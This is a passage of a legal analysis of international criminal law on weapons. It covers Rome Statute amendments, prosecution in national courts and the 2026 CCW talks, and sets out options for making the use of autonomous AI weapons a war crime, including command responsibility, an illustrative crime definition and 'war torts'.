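In *Chemical weapons and the ICC*, the barrister Sheryn Omeri agreed with the earlier view. She argued that an amendment becomes part of the Rome Statute once the states parties adopt it, and that a referral lets the prosecutor apply the Statute as it then stands. She accepted that this could expose a non-party's nationals to prosecution for a crime for which the Court could not try the nationals of a non-accepting party. The difference has a basis in the text, since Article 121(5) expressly protects non-accepting parties, while non-parties can rely only on the preambles. A referral is therefore more likely to remove the limits for a non-party like Syria than for a state party that has declined the amendment.

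Even a valid Security Council referral would not solve the problem of prosecuting earlier acts that were not yet crimes under customary international law. Russia could also veto a referral concerning its own soldiers in Ukraine.

### Prosecution in national courts

Article 121(5) limits only the International Criminal Court. National courts apply their own criminal law, and by October 2024, 68 states had passed laws for prosecuting Rome Statute crimes at home. Since 2002, Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law has punished the use of poison, biological and chemical weapons, and expanding bullets in both international and non-international armed conflicts. Germany criminalized the use of biological weapons 15 years before the Assembly adopted its amendment on them. In 2024, the German parliament added blinding lasers and weapons that injure with undetectable fragments to the code.

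German courts may try these crimes even when a foreigner commits them abroad against other foreigners. Prosecutors can decline such a case if the suspect is not in Germany and is unlikely to come. Dutch law is narrower, requiring the suspect to be in the Netherlands when neither the suspect nor the victim is Dutch.

Ukraine can try captured Russian soldiers for crimes committed on its territory. Article 438 of its criminal code punishes the use of means of warfare that international law prohibits, without listing them, so prosecutors do not need a separate crime for each weapon.

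The main obstacle to trying foreign soldiers and officials is the immunity that Akande raised in the debate on customary law. In his view, a German court would have a strong legal basis for trying a foreign officer for using biological weapons, but a weaker one for trying an officer for using a blinding laser if the officer's state had never accepted that crime.

### No known weapons charges at the Court

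The Court appears never to have publicly charged anyone with any of the weapons crimes in Article 8. Omeri, writing after the gas attacks of 2013 and 2014 in Syria, was surprised that the Court had not prosecuted any case involving chemical weapons. The arrest warrants against Russians that the Court made public in 2023 and 2024 concern the deportation of children and strikes on the electricity grid.

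Limits on jurisdiction explain part of this record. Iraq gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, but the Court's jurisdiction began only on 1 July 2002. The Court also lacked jurisdiction over the Syrian attacks because the referral failed. In 2005, however, a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for supplying Iraq with chemicals used to make mustard gas.

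Prosecutors also have little need for the weapons crimes when the victims are civilians, because they can charge the attack without proving which weapon the attackers used. Akande made this point about Syria.

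## Making the use of an AI weapon a war crime

No state appears to have proposed adding autonomous or other AI weapons to Article 8. The working group on amendments had proposals from seven states before it in 2024, according to the Assembly of States Parties, but none concerned AI weapons. The amendments section of the Assembly's *ICC-ASP/24/Res.6* (2025) also mentions no new weapons crime and only urges states to ratify earlier amendments.

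The Assembly has little room for a new proposal. It plans a meeting in 2027 and a special session in 2029 on the crime of aggression. Its 2026 session opened on 30 November in The Hague instead of New York because the United States has sanctioned the Court's elected officials and some delegations face visa restrictions. The session lasts 8 days instead of 11 (Jimenez Martinez, *Governing Under Siege*, 2026).

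Campaigners have focused mainly on a weapons treaty, while legal scholars have mostly debated whether the existing war crimes are enough.

### The missing ban

The weapons crimes added to the Rome Statute in 2010 and 2017 were all based on bans that states had agreed at least two decades earlier. The amendment procedure does not require a prior ban, but without one, a soldier could go to prison for using a weapon that his government may lawfully buy and issue to him. The Assembly of States Parties would also have to decide itself which autonomous weapons are unacceptable.

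States discuss whether to ban autonomous weapons mainly under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. A 1995 protocol to the convention bans blinding lasers, and campaigners want a similar ban on some autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes to outlaw weapons that by their nature operate without "meaningful human control", and weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select people as targets. The proposal would also require states to maintain human control over all other weapons that select targets.

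The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 could have started negotiations on such rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted it within a year. Russia and the United States weakened the text over the following days. By Thursday evening the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and by Friday delegates were discussing a "framework protocol" that few of them could explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the majority offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", wording that no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed.

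The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. According to Løvold, Russia and the United States got the outcome they wanted, because either can still veto binding rules in the CCW.

Løvold concludes that states that want such rules must now pursue them outside the CCW, as supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines did in 1997 and supporters of bans on cluster munitions did in 2008. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations, wants a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". Russia and the United States would probably not join a treaty made this way, but their absence would matter less for a new war crime than for disarmament. Neither is a party to the Rome Statute, so neither has a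 vote in the Assembly, which could still borrow the treaty's definition. Resistance in the Assembly would come from states parties. Two of them, the United Kingdom and Australia, opposed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2019.

### What Article 8 already covers

Most of the crimes in Article 8 apply regardless of the weapon used. A commander who sets a drone to attack everyone in a market is guilty of intentionally directing an attack against civilians, just as if he had ordered riflemen to do it. This is a crime in both international and non-international armed conflicts. In international conflicts, Article 8 also criminalizes launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. It lists no equivalent crime for non-international conflicts.

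The Court's prosecutor has taken the same approach to computers. In December 2025 his office published a policy on cyber-enabled crimes, which shows that the Rome Statute is "technology-neutral", according to Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes*. The *Position Paper* from a group within the Court's bar association (ICCBA) had welcomed the draft policy for including conduct that AI facilitates. These documents concern how people commit existing crimes. A policy cannot create a new crime, so using an autonomous weapon against soldiers is still lawful under Article 8 if the attack is otherwise lawful.

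### When a commander only takes a risk

The harder case is a commander who wants to hit soldiers but knows that the weapon sometimes mistakes civilians for them. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which defines the intent that most crimes require, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the 2014 appeal of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the Court's judges read that phrase to require virtual certainty. Knowing of a risk is therefore not enough, even if the risk is serious and the commander accepts it.

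A commander who uses many AI weapons can be nearly certain that civilians will be attacked, even if any one weapon will probably make no mistake. Suppose a commander sends 200 drones into a town, and each has a 2 percent chance of attacking a civilian. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one drone attacks a civilian is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. But drones that run the same software are likely to fail together, which lowers the chance of any such attack and raises the number of victims if one happens.

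Even near-certainty may not be enough for a conviction. The crime of attacking civilians requires the accused to have intended civilians to be the object of the attack, and this commander can say that he was aiming at soldiers. The crime of excessive harm requires him to know that the harm will be clearly excessive, and a few expected deaths may not meet that standard. Prosecutors have one helpful precedent in the Court's 2019 conviction of the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda. The trial judges held that attacking civilians can include firing at an area without aiming at a military target, if the attacker knows that civilians are there. A commander who releases poorly tested drones over a crowded district resembles that attacker, but one who releases well-tested drones that usually find soldiers does not.

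Lawyers call it a responsibility gap when a machine does what would be a war crime if a soldier did it deliberately, but no person had the required state of mind. The legal scholar Marta Bo wrote a 2021 article about the gap and the mental element of the crime of attacking civilians. Sceptics such as Carrie McDougall, writing in 2019, think that before debating the gap, lawyers should ask whether a weapon can be used within the law of armed conflict, because deploying one that cannot is already unlawful.

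That answer works better for states than for commanders. A state that fields an uncontrollable weapon breaches its obligations, but the Court can convict the commander only if he acted with intent and knowledge. The sceptics are right that this gap existed before AI, since a gunner who carelessly shells the wrong street may also escape Article 8. With an autonomous weapon, however, there may be no gunner whose choice of target the Court can examine.

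Article 28, on command responsibility, sets a lower standard of knowledge. A military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026), a paper on autonomous cyber weapons, warns against relying on older cases to argue that a commander who has read a weapon's manual should have known what it would do. In the case of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić, the appeals judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a negligence standard and required that the commander had information that put him on notice. The Rome Statute's wording is broader, but an autonomous system may act too fast for a commander to have any warning before the harm occurs.

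Article 28 poses a more basic obstacle because it covers crimes committed by "forces", which naturally means people. A machine cannot commit a crime because it cannot form the intent. Command responsibility is therefore useful mainly when soldiers misuse an autonomous weapon and their superior lets them.

States could close the gap by writing a lower mental standard into a new crime, since Article 30 allows exceptions. Vanuatu's pending proposal on ecocide is an example. According to the Assembly of States Parties, it would punish certain acts committed with knowledge of "a substantial likelihood" of severe environmental damage, including acts done with "reckless disregard" for clearly excessive damage. A similar crime could cover launching an autonomous weapon despite a substantial likelihood that it will attack civilians. Its sponsors would have to explain why taking the same risk with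 other weapons, such as howitzers, should not also be a crime.

### An illustrative crime

The alternative is to punish the choice of weapon, as the weapons amendments do. The text below is only an illustration, modelled on the laser crime of 2017:

> Employing weapons specifically designed, as their only combat function or one of several, to select and attack human beings without further human intervention once activated.

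In addition to the usual link to an armed conflict, the prosecutor would have to prove that the accused used such a weapon and knew what it could do. It would not matter whether the weapon hit a soldier or a civilian, or what the accused expected it to hit.

The words "human beings" exclude systems that shoot down incoming missiles. The 2026 definition by the CCW's expert group instead covers systems "capable of" engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider this far too broad, because a weapon that attacks only objects can kill someone with falling debris. They also point out that the usual definition, a weapon that selects and engages targets without further intervention, covers landmines and could extend to combat dogs. The illustrative crime probably also covers anti-personnel mines, since they are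 built to explode when a person steps on them. Its drafters would reopen the dispute that has stalled Belgium's mines proposal unless they expressly excluded mines.

The drafters could instead define the crime by the lack of meaningful human control. The two tests give different results:

| Weapon and use | Designed to attack people without further intervention? | Used without meaningful human control? |
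|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine that explodes when a person steps on it | Probably | Yes |
| Drone with an autonomous mode, flown by hand | Yes | No |
| Drone that proposes human targets, with a soldier approving each in a second or two | No | Unclear |
| Remote-controlled drone to which its unit has added autonomous targeting software | Unclear | Yes |

The control test addresses campaigners' concerns more directly, but it is hard to apply in a criminal trial. Human Rights Watch divides meaningful human control into decision-making, technological and operational components, and a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular combination of them was inadequate. Since courts resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, a soldier who had only one second to approve a target would have a good defence. The design test is more predictable but easier to evade, because a manufacturer can add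 an approval button that nobody has time to use properly. Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on selecting people by weight, heat or sound would suit a criminal court better, since experts can examine what data a weapon uses.

Both tests leave out much military AI. Software that recommends targets falls outside the illustrative crime if a person makes the final decision, even with little thought. The crime's definition also does not mention AI, so it could cover a purely mechanical device.

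Software updates create a problem that the drafters of the laser crime did not face. A laser's hardware largely determines whether it can blind someone permanently, whereas an update can quickly give an ordinary drone the ability to choose its own targets. Because the manufacturer did not design the drone for that, a soldier who uses it may escape liability under the illustrative text, like a soldier who shines a laser rangefinder into an enemy's eyes. Changing "designed" to "designed or configured at the time of use" would solve this. The text should also require that the autonomous function was active, because otherwise a pilot who flew the drone by hand throughout would commit the crime.

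Weapons that keep learning after deployment are a harder case still, since their behaviour can change without anyone installing anything. Lundgren and Wood argue that such systems almost certainly could not pass the tests required before use. If an army fielded one anyway, the crime would apply as long as the weapon could select and attack people on its own at the time a soldier activated it.

The word "employing" also needs a definition. A drone may patrol for hours between its launch and its first attack, and it may return without attacking anyone. Malik and colleagues note that this delay lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do. The drafters could avoid this by defining employment as activating the weapon for an attack, so that the court only has to ask what the accused knew at activation. This is the illustrative crime's main advantage over the existing ones. If employment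 instead required an attack on a person, activation alone could still be punishable as an attempt.

Under Article 30, the user would have to know the facts that put the weapon in the forbidden category, but not that the law forbids it. A commander who chose a drone for its autonomous mode could not claim ignorance of those facts. A private who did not know that the drone begins to choose its own targets when jamming cuts the radio link would have a defence. To prove knowledge, prosecutors would look for training records, mission settings and warnings from the manufacturer.

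Developers would remain hard to prosecute, since designing or selling a weapon is not employing it. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers those who provide the means for a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, but an engineer may say that her purpose was to fulfil a contract. The new crime would still help prosecutors, because at present a developer's software may kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime that she could have assisted. If using the weapon were itself a crime, she could be charged with assisting the user's crime.

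The amendment would have the same limits as earlier ones for states parties that declined it and for non-parties such as Russia and the United States. Governments would also object, as they did in 2017, that the conduct was not already criminal under customary international law, and they would have better grounds this time.

### Listing in the annex

The annex clause would be a worse route. It requires a comprehensive prohibition, and the CCW instrument may not prohibit anything. Even a treaty like the one Human Rights Watch proposes would ban only some autonomous weapons, so the annex could list only those. The clause also requires the weapon to be inherently indiscriminate or to cause unnecessary suffering by its nature. A drone that reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians and kills with an ordinary explosive meets neither test, however strongly people object to a machine choosing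 whom to kill. Finally, the crime would apply only in wars between states.

### Penal clauses in weapons treaties

A weapons treaty can require its members to punish violations in their own courts. Article 9 of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty requires each party to take all appropriate measures, "including the imposition of penal sanctions", to prevent and suppress prohibited activities by persons or on territory under its control. The CCW's protocol on mines and booby traps, as amended in 1996, requires penal sanctions for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in violation of its rules, but the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no such clause.

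A penal clause in a treaty would affect developers more than a new crime at the Court would. The Mine Ban Treaty also forbids its parties to develop and produce mines, so its penal clause, Article 9, covers work done outside armed conflict. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could require states to prosecute a company for building a forbidden weapon, even if no one has used it.

The treaty's weakness is that each government would enforce the ban mainly against its own people. A state that decides to break the treaty is unlikely to prosecute the officers who carry out that decision, and foreign courts may have to respect their immunity. The International Criminal Court was created for such cases, so supporters of the ban have reason to want both a treaty and a crime the Court can prosecute. They could start with the treaty and later ask the Assembly of States Parties to adopt the treaty's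 definition, as Belgium proposed for mines.

### War torts

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed making the state pay instead of finding a guilty individual. She uses the term "war torts" for serious violations of the law of armed conflict that give rise to state responsibility, by analogy with the civil wrongs for which courts award damages. Malik and colleagues cite her proposal as an answer to the problem that an autonomous system cannot form criminal intent. They add that existing law already attributes the acts of a state's armed forces to that state, so it does not matter whether a soldier or a machine selected the target.

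Crootof's proposal to make states liable is more promising for the victims of a software error than a war crime, because they would need to show that the state's weapon attacked them unlawfully but not what a commander knew. The main difficulty is finding a court. The International Criminal Court cannot try states, and the International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Victims would therefore need a treaty or a claims commission to collect compensation. A rich state might also treat compensation as a cost of using the weapon, which is a reason to keep criminal penalties for commanders who deliberately use it against civilians.
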